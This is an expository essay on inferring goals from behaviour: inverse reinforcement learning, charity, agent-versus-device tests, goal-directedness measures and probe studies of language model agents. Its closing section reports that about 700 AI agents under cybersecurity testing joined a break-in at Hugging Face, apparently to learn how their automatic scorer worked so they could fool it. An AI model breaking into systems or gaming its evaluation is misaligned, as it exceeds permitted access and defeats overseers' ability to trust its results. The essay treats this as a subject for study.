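Random behaviour is different. It is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture, so it can be optimal but not uniquely optimal. It can be uniquely optimal if the observer also limits what the system can remember. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits all look the same and she cannot remember whether she has passed one. If she always exits or always continues, she never succeeds. If she exits with probability one half each time, she has a one-in-four chance, and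 no other memoryless policy does as well.

These theorems concern which attributions are consistent with behaviour, not which are sensible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does, although their framework does not yet rank attributions. Even so, finding a goal and a set of beliefs that make a system's behaviour optimal does not show that the system is an agent, because an observer could find them for any deterministic device.

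It also makes precise the point that nobody could infer the desires of the man with the umbrella without knowing his beliefs. In classical decision theory, a person's preferences usually determine their numerical representation up to fairly simple transformations. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead of preferences, and different combinations of goals and beliefs that fit the same behaviour may have nothing in common.

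### Charity

Philosophers met a similar problem in interpreting speech. Davidson assumed that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Without it, an interpreter could take any sentence to express some bizarre belief. Charity about beliefs excludes a system that thinks a step to the left would ruin everything, since the belief is false and nothing in the system's history would explain it. Charity about reasoning excludes a planner that always takes the worst action. An IRL algorithm that uses the true transitions and assumes optimal behaviour is extremely charitable about both beliefs and reasoning.

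Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. People routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and their judgements often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity cannot explain this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people also share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, and charity is one of them. The name recalls Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and they regard their theorem as an instance of that claim.

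For Davidson, nobody can interpret a speaker at all without charity, so an interpretivist can say that a charitable interpretation is the correct one. A realist has to treat charity as an assumption about the system's inner workings, which is probably safe for healthy animals but may not be for an unfamiliar machine. An instrumentalist needs charity only to give useful predictions. She can't work out from those predictions how to help the system, because she would predict the same behaviour if she assumed that it had the opposite goal and always chose the worst action for achieving it.

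The completely perverse planner may not be a real rival. Engineers often design machines to minimise a cost function, and nobody thinks such a machine wants high costs and fails to get them. Minimising a number is the same procedure as maximising its negative. The action-based theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. If so, a system that reliably reaches the right-hand square does not desire to avoid it.

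This argument works less well for partial failures. Suppose someone smokes every day and says every day that she wants to stop. Perhaps she wants to smoke and says what others expect to hear, or she wants to stop and has poor self-control. She is mostly rational on both accounts, so charity gives no reason to prefer either. Asking her more questions may help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

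### What the observer can add

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to make planners more realistic either by adding known features of human behaviour by hand or by learning the planner from data. Owain Evans and colleagues took the first approach. Standard models discount the future at a constant rate, but people seem to discount more steeply over short delays. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. No constant rate fits both choices, because the first requires a daily discount factor below 0.91 and the second one above it. Both choices follow if the person instead divides each amount by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in days and picks the larger result. Evans and colleagues built such biases into the planner and inferred people's biases and preferences together.

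An observer who knows about this bias no longer has to explain the two choices by a strange preference for receiving money on particular dates. She can also predict that the person will change her mind as the 30th day approaches. But she needed to know about the bias beforehand, and researchers discovered it by offering people choices like these and assuming that they preferred more money to less, a normative assumption that hardly anybody would dispute.

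Adding biases to the planner seems to improve the results. Skalse and Abate describe an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology. A wrong planner could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, and an observer with a correct planner can still infer the wrong reward if they are mistaken about which options were available.

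Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this work as using two kinds of extra information. The first was the assumption that the demonstrator is close to Boltzmann-rational, which let the algorithm start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour. The second was a set of examples where the goal is already known, from which the algorithm could learn the planner by supervised learning. For instance, if someone has to collect green blocks and is always late, an observer can learn that she tends to be late and allow for this on other tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faced significant practical challenges. The approach also assumes that people plan in the same way on tasks they choose as on tasks they are given.

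Armstrong and Mindermann would prefer researchers to state a few normative assumptions openly and infer the rest from data. An observer might assume, for example, that nobody wants to be late. Stating this assumption makes her attributions usable and lets others see which part came from the data and which part she supplied. Anyone who disagrees can change the assumption and check whether the inferred goal changes. It doesn't make her attributions true, since someone with different assumptions could fit the same behaviour equally well.

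Evidence from inside the system can help identify a goal when better assumptions cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals have exactly opposite rewards for this hand, and Alice acts rationally in both cases.

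If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer could tell from the code which goal she has, even after seeing only one decision. For a realist, this is the kind of evidence that could make the attribution true.

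But the observer has to know what the parts of the program represent. She can easily tell the two versions apart because the programmer has given the variables helpful names, but a human brain has no labels. If someone replaced the names with random letters, she would have to work out that one number tracks the chance of winning. She could compare that number with the cards and Bob's behaviour over many hands, and see how changing it affects Alice's decisions. This would test her interpretation in ways that watching the game cannot, although she would again be relying on assumptions about what it takes for an inner state to represent something.

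## Deciding when a goal explains more than a mechanism

Before an observer asks which goal a system has, she can ask whether it makes sense to credit it with one at all. IRL algorithms do not test this. They search only among reward functions, so applying one to a washing machine would produce a reward function for it. A good fit does not settle the matter either, since every deterministic device has some combination of goal and beliefs that fits its behavior. The observer has to compare the goal with a rival description that doesn't mention goals.

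### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a "device", with a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an "agent", with a goal that its outputs serve. An observer can describe any system either way, so they calculate which description is more probable given what the system has done. They equate devices with Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance, although an input-output rule does not specify what a system is made of.

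Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the goal description and the mechanical one are about equally simple. At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

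The calculation has four steps:

1. The observer lists the rules that a device might follow and gives each a prior probability. She then averages the probabilities that these rules give to the observed behaviour.
2. She lists the goals that an agent might have and works out the best actions for each. She assumes that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, and averages over the goals and over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This is a form of Bayesian IRL.
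3. She gives "device" and "agent" a prior probability of one half each.
4. She applies Bayes' rule, which with equal priors gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

If the observer lists thousands of goals, one of them will probably fit the behaviour, but averaging over the goals limits this advantage because each starts with a small share of the prior probability. A goal that she tailored to the behaviour, like the lectern's, therefore adds little support for explaining the behaviour by goals.

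### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that could move up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the kind of square in front of them and their last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The possible agents each had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons.

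The table gives each path's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under each description. A lower value means a better fit. If the two columns differ by *d*, the path is *e*ᵈ times as probable under the description with the lower value.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| heads straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
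| reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| changes balloons partway, one goal assumed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| changes balloons partway, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours "agent" by 6.85, or about 940 to 1. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it favours "agent" even more strongly. That balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule would be unlikely to get there by accident. Someone might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but a rule for turning at walls describes it much better than any of the four listed goals. (The final probability that Orseau and colleagues report for the wall-follower is less extreme than these figures imply, but it also favours "device" overwhelmingly.)

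A plain list of the moves, as in Dennett's bit map, gives a baseline for these figures. Each of four equally likely moves adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the list's length, so a list of 25 moves has a length of 34.66. The device description of the circling triangle is much shorter than this, while the agent description is longer. For the random path, the list has a length of 138.63, which is shorter than either description. Bayes' rule still gives a 92 per cent probability that this triangle is a device, because the method allows only two answers. Pure chance, added as a third possibility with an equal prior, would have had a probability of about 95 per cent.

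### What the observer has to supply

The observer classifies the triangle that changed balloons as a device if she assumes that agents keep one goal throughout, and as an agent if she allows them to switch goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed switching because Baker and colleagues had found that people interpret movement this way. That finding is a good reason to allow switching, but it is a fact about human observers rather than about the triangle itself.

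The three-square system shows how much depends on the observer's lists. Suppose it starts on the left and moves right ten times, once from the left-hand square, once from the middle and eight times from the right. If the observer has no idea how probable a move is, the chance of seeing it *n* times in a row averages 1/(*n* + 1). The path therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/36, if the system is a device with a separate rule for each square. If the system is an agent that wants the right-hand square, the probability is 1/11, because one error rate covers all ten moves.

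| Devices listed | Goals listed | P(path), device | P(path), agent | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a separate rule for each square | left or right | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| the same rule on every square | left or right | 1/11 | 1/11 | 50% |
| a separate rule for each square | middle only | 1/36 | 1/990 | 4% |

In the first row, the goal does better because it predicts the moves on all three squares at once. The devices in the second row include the circuit that always issues the command "right", so further moves to the right would not break the tie. In the third row, the observer did not think of the correct goal.

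Even the 77 per cent is less informative than it looks. Half of it comes from the possibility that the system wants the left-hand square but always moves the wrong way, which is allowed because ε can be as high as 1. The problem is milder on the grid, where an agent that always errs usually has several wrong moves available.

An observer can't easily avoid these choices by listing every rule that a computer program could express and giving shorter programs higher priors, because some of those programs contain a planner and a goal. An agent's description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises slow programs. This prior may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, and the researchers suggest lowering the prior for goals to compensate.

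The resulting probability depends on both the system's behaviour and the observer's hypotheses, so Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. The method captures much of Dennett's idea of a real pattern, because it in effect favours the shorter description. But Dennett counts a pattern as real even if nobody can find it, whereas this method can detect only patterns that the observer has included among her hypotheses.

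### Finding beliefs in internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do not compare predictions. They assume that the observer already knows how the machine works, and ask whether she can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system cannot see the true state and has to infer it from its inputs. An interpretation must meet three conditions:

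- it assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states of the world;
- when an input arrives, the machine's next internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule requires;
- the machine's output must be the best action for that belief, given some reward function.

In their example, the machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its confidence that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. Suppose *m* is 0, so the machine is certain the variable is 2. It takes the first of its two actions. According to the model, the variable will now be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the machine is three times as likely to receive input 1 if the variable is 2. If it receives input 1, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of 1/4. The machine's own rule for changing state, 15/(6*m* + 20) − 1/2, also gives 1/4. The machine takes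 its first action when *m* is below 0.1188 and its second otherwise, which is the best policy for the rewards in the example.

Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs about the hidden variable to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. The variable therefore does not have to exist, and the test does not depend on the machine's real surroundings.

This makes the test very easy to pass. For any deterministic machine of this kind, the observer can suppose that the hidden state of the world is an exact copy of the machine's own state and changes in the same way with each input, and that the machine gets a reward for whatever output it produces. All three conditions then hold, but she has learned nothing about the machine. A consistent interpretation is therefore worth having only if it is also simple or useful, which the test does not measure.

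Biehl and Virgo use "agent" for the pair of a machine and an interpretation. They therefore test a relation between the two, which does not depend on the observer's cleverness or expectations. The link with real patterns is weaker than in Orseau and colleagues' method. An interpretation can ignore detail, because several internal states may correspond to the same belief, but it does not have to be shorter than a full description of the machine. It also has to be exact, whereas Dennett's bar codes remain real patterns even with a quarter of the dots flipped. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as a precise example and do not claim that it suits living organisms.

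### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, no description can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Under the causal test they propose instead, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

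Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

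| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should choose left in the second and third rows and right in the others, once it has had enough trials to discover the change. A mouse that always goes right fails the test, even though right is the best choice in the first row.

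The same method can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, and the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it was seeking its position only as a way to get cheese. Swapping the controls of the three-square system could show that the system adapts, but not what goal the adaptation serves.

For Kenton and colleagues, whether a simple machine is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. A thermostat would carry on as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced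 a different policy, but the policy no longer adapts once training is over.

The two methods therefore give different answers for AlphaGo's network. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, whereas a frozen network would usually fail the causal test. The goal of winning is a good description of how the network plays ordinary Go. But if the rules were changed so that the player with less territory won, that goal would predict very different moves, while the network would presumably go on playing as before.

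This test comes closest to measuring a fact about the system, because what the system would do doesn't depend on who is watching. The result still depends on which variables the observer includes in her model. If she left out the cheese, she would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in a particular place. Kenton and colleagues give another example, a learning system in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed model, the critic and actor are two agents with different goals, but in a coarser model they form a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

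The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. The method might therefore miss a system like Stich's boy at the lemonade stand, who wants the right answer but is bad at sums. As for real patterns, the test checks whether the pattern would hold in situations that have not arisen, which matters to anyone who uses the goal to make new predictions. It does not measure how short or accurate a goal description is.

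### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's emphasis on prediction. They objected that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables count as "mechanisms" that an experimenter can change. An observer can draw the same causal model with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness in degrees.

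Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a goal predicts a system's actions better than chance does. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these policies follow a version of the Boltzmann formula, each with its own β. The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

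Here π_β(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the Boltzmann policy assigns to the action the system took, *n* is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Because the observer uses whichever β predicts best, doubling all the rewards does not change the score.

Suppose that a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is ln 2, because the formula then gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, for going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is

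0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would give ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chose at random would score 0.

A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since failing so consistently is not accidental either, and mention that one could give such a score a negative sign.

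A score of 0.19 nats is about 0.28 bits, the same as the saving per dot in a bar code with 20 per cent noise. MEG is therefore the nearest of these measures to the test in *Real Patterns*, with chance as the baseline in place of the bit map. But it does not count the bits needed to describe the goal. If the observer doesn't know the goal, she searches a class of reward functions for the one with the highest score. With a rich enough class, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal, and note that one could instead penalise complicated goals.

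They tried the measure on a four-by-ten grid where a system had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward function. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, a surprisingly large drop given that it still pursued the goal most of the time. This is presumably because the Boltzmann formula assigns a low probability to serious mistakes, while this policy made them as often as harmless ones. When the algorithm could choose the reward function instead of using the true one, the same policy scored 26.1.

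In a second experiment, the researchers extended the goal from one square to three. The score of the optimal policy for the true reward function fell to 16.8, because more policies could now succeed by luck. When they left the reward function open, the score stayed above 32. The system always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal than the one they had set predicted its behavior better.

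MEG also separates ends from means less well than the causal test does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a goal only through some intermediate state, its MEG score for that state is at least as high as its score for the goal. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow.

The score depends on the policy, its surroundings and the variables the observer chose to measure, but not on her priors. It compares the goal only with chance, not with the best mechanical description. The circuit that always moves right gets the same score for the goal of reaching the right-hand square as a planner that works out each move. An observer who wants to know whether the goal explains more than the mechanism still needs a rival description, like Orseau and colleagues' devices, to compare it with.

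### Whether the answer can be objective

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a matter of degree. It requires a system to act towards some objective, to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. It excludes thermostats because they have no such representation and do not adapt. An autonomous car can predict the effects of steering and braking and adjust to conditions, while a human being can also imagine what would have happened otherwise. The researchers based these grades on judgement, not measurement. Their second condition also requires a representation inside the system, which Kenton and colleagues' experiments do not.

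*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It examines the assumptions behind behavioural tests and attempts to find goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

The calculations above support the weaker conclusion that each method requires the observer to make choices, such as which goals to list or which variables to measure, but once she has made them the answer is not up to her. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but people can still measure it, and physicists have a rule for converting it from one frame to another. These methods have no such rule for converting a verdict from one set of goals or variables to another, so two observers who made different choices may be unable to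 tell whether they disagree about the system.

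## Attributing goals to language models

Observers who disagree about a system's goals should agree about which system they mean. This is easy with a mouse, but with a language model there are three main candidates. The network is the set of numbers that training produced, and it can take part in thousands of conversations at once. The character is whoever the text portrays, such as a helpful assistant or the villain of a story a user requested. The conversation is a single run of the network, together with its instructions and everything written so far. Researchers call a language model an agent when it can also act, for example by choosing moves in a game or running programs. Each run of an agent is a conversation in this sense.

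Language models also provide evidence that nobody could get from a mouse. Researchers can restart the same situation as often as they like and record the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act.

### Recovering a reward the researchers already knew

The simplest way to check whether IRL works on a language model is to train one on a known reward and try to recover it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make the models write less toxic text, with a classifier's score as the reward. They paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the untrained one, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The search gave double weight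 to mistakes, where the toxic text scored higher, as in Ng and Russell's method for large worlds.

The researchers tested the recovered rewards on 500 online comments, half of them toxic. They report that the smaller model's reward classified 84 per cent of the comments correctly and the larger model's 89 per cent. But according to their appendix, the smaller model's reward identified only half of the toxic comments and 99 per cent of the non-toxic ones, which would make its overall accuracy about 75 per cent, not 84.

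In any case, sorting other people's comments is different from predicting what the trained model will write. A more useful test was to train the original models again, using the recovered reward instead of the true one. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before training | After training on the true reward | After training on the recovered reward |
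| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. We can learn little from the larger model, because even the true reward hardly changed it.

Abbeel and Ng showed with their apprentice that this kind of success does not require the right reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 reward functions for the smaller model, one from each round of the calculation. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. That explanation seems doubtful, since all 60 functions came from a model trained on a single reward.

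A realist would not count the recovered reward as a goal found inside the model. The reward is a weighted sum of activations taken from the model before its toxicity training. These activations show that the model already represented something related to toxicity, but not whether the trained model uses that representation to choose words. The researchers also gave the algorithm labels showing which texts were toxic. An auditor who didn't know what a company had trained its model to do would first have to guess which property mattered.

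One failure in the experiment was helpful because it showed that IRL can return a visibly useless answer when there is little to find. The toxicity training had barely changed the smaller model, and the reward function IRL returned gave toxic and harmless comments almost the same average score (406 and 407). Training on that reward made the model more toxic than before.

### A map inside an agent

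If an agent fails to reach a square, it may not be trying to get there or it may not know the way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by looking inside a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

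The agent made the best move 97 per cent of the time on grids of 7 by 7 squares and 79 per cent on grids of 15 by 15. It always did so on open floors, but only 67 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The attributed goal therefore helps predict moves in rearranged surroundings, unlike a lectern's supposed desire to stay put.

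When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves in that grid were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the instructions were competing with an association learned from text about games, in which picking up keys usually helps. An observer could equally say that the agent slightly wants keys. Both descriptions fit the same moves, so this is another example of the problem of the unknown planner.

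To find out what information the agent had about the grid, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from the agent's activations. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and it placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers treated the resulting map as the agent's belief. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on this map, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from the lack of a goal.

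Some of these matches were probably luck. On an open floor, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often count as right on a slightly inaccurate map. In mazes, where only one move is right at each step, the figure fell to 37 per cent. The real grid also explained more of the agent's moves overall than the decoded map did.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using a second probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the agent had reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the agent had reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

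This study both predicts behaviour and finds an inner correlate of it, but a realist should ask what kind of mental state that correlate corresponds to. A map with the goal square marked on it is more like a belief than a desire, because an agent trying to avoid that square would need the same map. The plan is a better candidate for a desire because it is directed at one particular outcome, although it may last only until the route is finished.

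A realist will also want the inner state to help produce the behaviour. The researchers tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. They copied activations from a run where they had moved the agent or the goal. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. Patching a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary. An observer can read the map from the activations, but nobody has yet shown that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

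### When actions do not follow from beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added IRL to the same kind of experiment in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They used the same model on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. A probe estimated where the agent believed it was and whether it had the key. A Boltzmann-rational form of IRL estimated how much the agent valued each situation by fitting values to its moves.

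The inferred values predicted 45 per cent of the agent's moves in situations new to the algorithm when the agent reasoned before moving, but only 29 per cent, barely better than guessing, when the researchers made it move without reasoning. In a control experiment on a grid with four rooms, the same procedure scored 45 per cent when it learned from the agent's moves and 96 per cent when it learned from an optimal planner's. The method can evidently recover a goal from behaviour that expresses one consistently.

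An observer would probably have done better by assuming that the agent's goal was the one in its instructions. When the researchers interrupted the agent partway through its reasoning and made it choose a move, it favoured one of the best 77 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because a square can have more than one best move.

Okcu and colleagues then measured how far the agent's moves departed from its own estimated beliefs and values. The belief-action gap for a move *a* is

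gap = max over *b* of E[ *g*(*s*′ after *b*) ] − E[ *g*(*s*′ after *a*) ]

Here *s*′ is the situation that a move leads to, *g* is its inferred value, and E is the average over where the probe says the agent might be. The gap is zero if no other move *b* would have looked better. A second quantity measures how much the agent would gain by knowing exactly where it was. The averages over 3,194 decisions were as follows:

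| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| value of knowing the true situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by more than 40 per cent, although the decoded beliefs had become less precise. The probe identified the agent's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the agent a better picture of its surroundings.

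Part of this may come from the arithmetic. Suppose moving right is worth 1 on square A and 0 on square B, moving left is worth the reverse, and the agent moves left. If the probe assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the agent being on A, the gap is 1. If it assigns only 60 per cent, moving right has an expected value of 0.6 and moving left 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. The value of knowing the true square rises from 0 to 0.4, and the total falls from 1 to 0.6. All three numbers change in the same direction as in the table, even though the agent makes the same move. A large gap can also mean that the observer has inferred the wrong values. This is likely before reasoning, when the inferred values hardly predict anything.

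Some other results do not depend on this calculation. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall, yet when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases are only illustrations, because Okcu and colleagues picked them from a set of failures. More systematically, they recorded 682 occasions on which the agent's preferred move changed while it was reasoning. At least one of its reports about its surroundings changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only 14 of those occasions. Dennett's fourth step, predicting action from belief and desire, evidently describes only roughly how this agent chooses a move.

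The written reasoning influenced the agent's moves much more than the activations did. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning copied from a different decision, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it would otherwise have made. Adding one sentence that recommended the agent's second choice nearly always changed its move if it had been undecided, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had put at least 95 per cent of its probability on one move. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction.

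This text is a good candidate for a realist who wants a state that actually produces the action. But that state belongs to the conversation rather than the network, because the network was the same throughout. The swaps also don't show that the agent's goal changed, because an agent that still wanted to reach the goal square and trusted its notes about how to get there would have been misled in the same way. Okcu and colleagues use words such as "belief" and "preference" for what they measured, but say that these are not evidence of intentionality.

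### Reading values from polite answers

People who taste a friend's bad cake have to balance honesty against kindness. Yoon and colleagues built a mathematical model of this in 2020, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to chatbots. The chatbot learns how many stars out of five a speaker would give the cake, and chooses among eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The model assigns each remark a total utility:

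*U* = ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

"Impression" measures how well the remark makes the speaker *seem* to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The speaker chooses remarks by the Boltzmann formula. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable, so this is IRL with three features that psychologists chose in advance.

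Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructing a chatbot to be informative raised its weight on informativeness, while instructing it to make someone feel good lowered that weight and raised its weight on impression. People given similar instructions shift in the same direction on informativeness, but less sharply. When a chatbot was allowed a small amount of reasoning, its responses conveyed more concern for information and less for kindness. In smaller models the researchers trained themselves, most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback data or the training method.

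The fitted weights also predicted answers that the researchers had held back, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This is a real prediction of new behaviour, but random weights are a weak baseline. A table of how often each remark goes with each number of stars might have predicted the answers just as well, without any reference to values. Murthy and colleagues say that these human goals may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

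Murthy and colleagues did not look for anything inside the models that corresponds to the values they measured, so their study gives a realist no internal evidence to examine. It also leaves open whose values it measured. One version of the task asks what a named speaker would most likely say. A chatbot that answers well has described that speaker's priorities, which need not be its own. Other versions put the chatbot in the speaker's place or address it as an assistant, but the study averages its main results over all the versions.

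### Why the agents broke in

Outside the laboratory, investigators may have to choose between possible motives after the event. In July 2026, about 700 of the agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined what the agents had done and written. The agents might have been trying to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators concluded that understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive.

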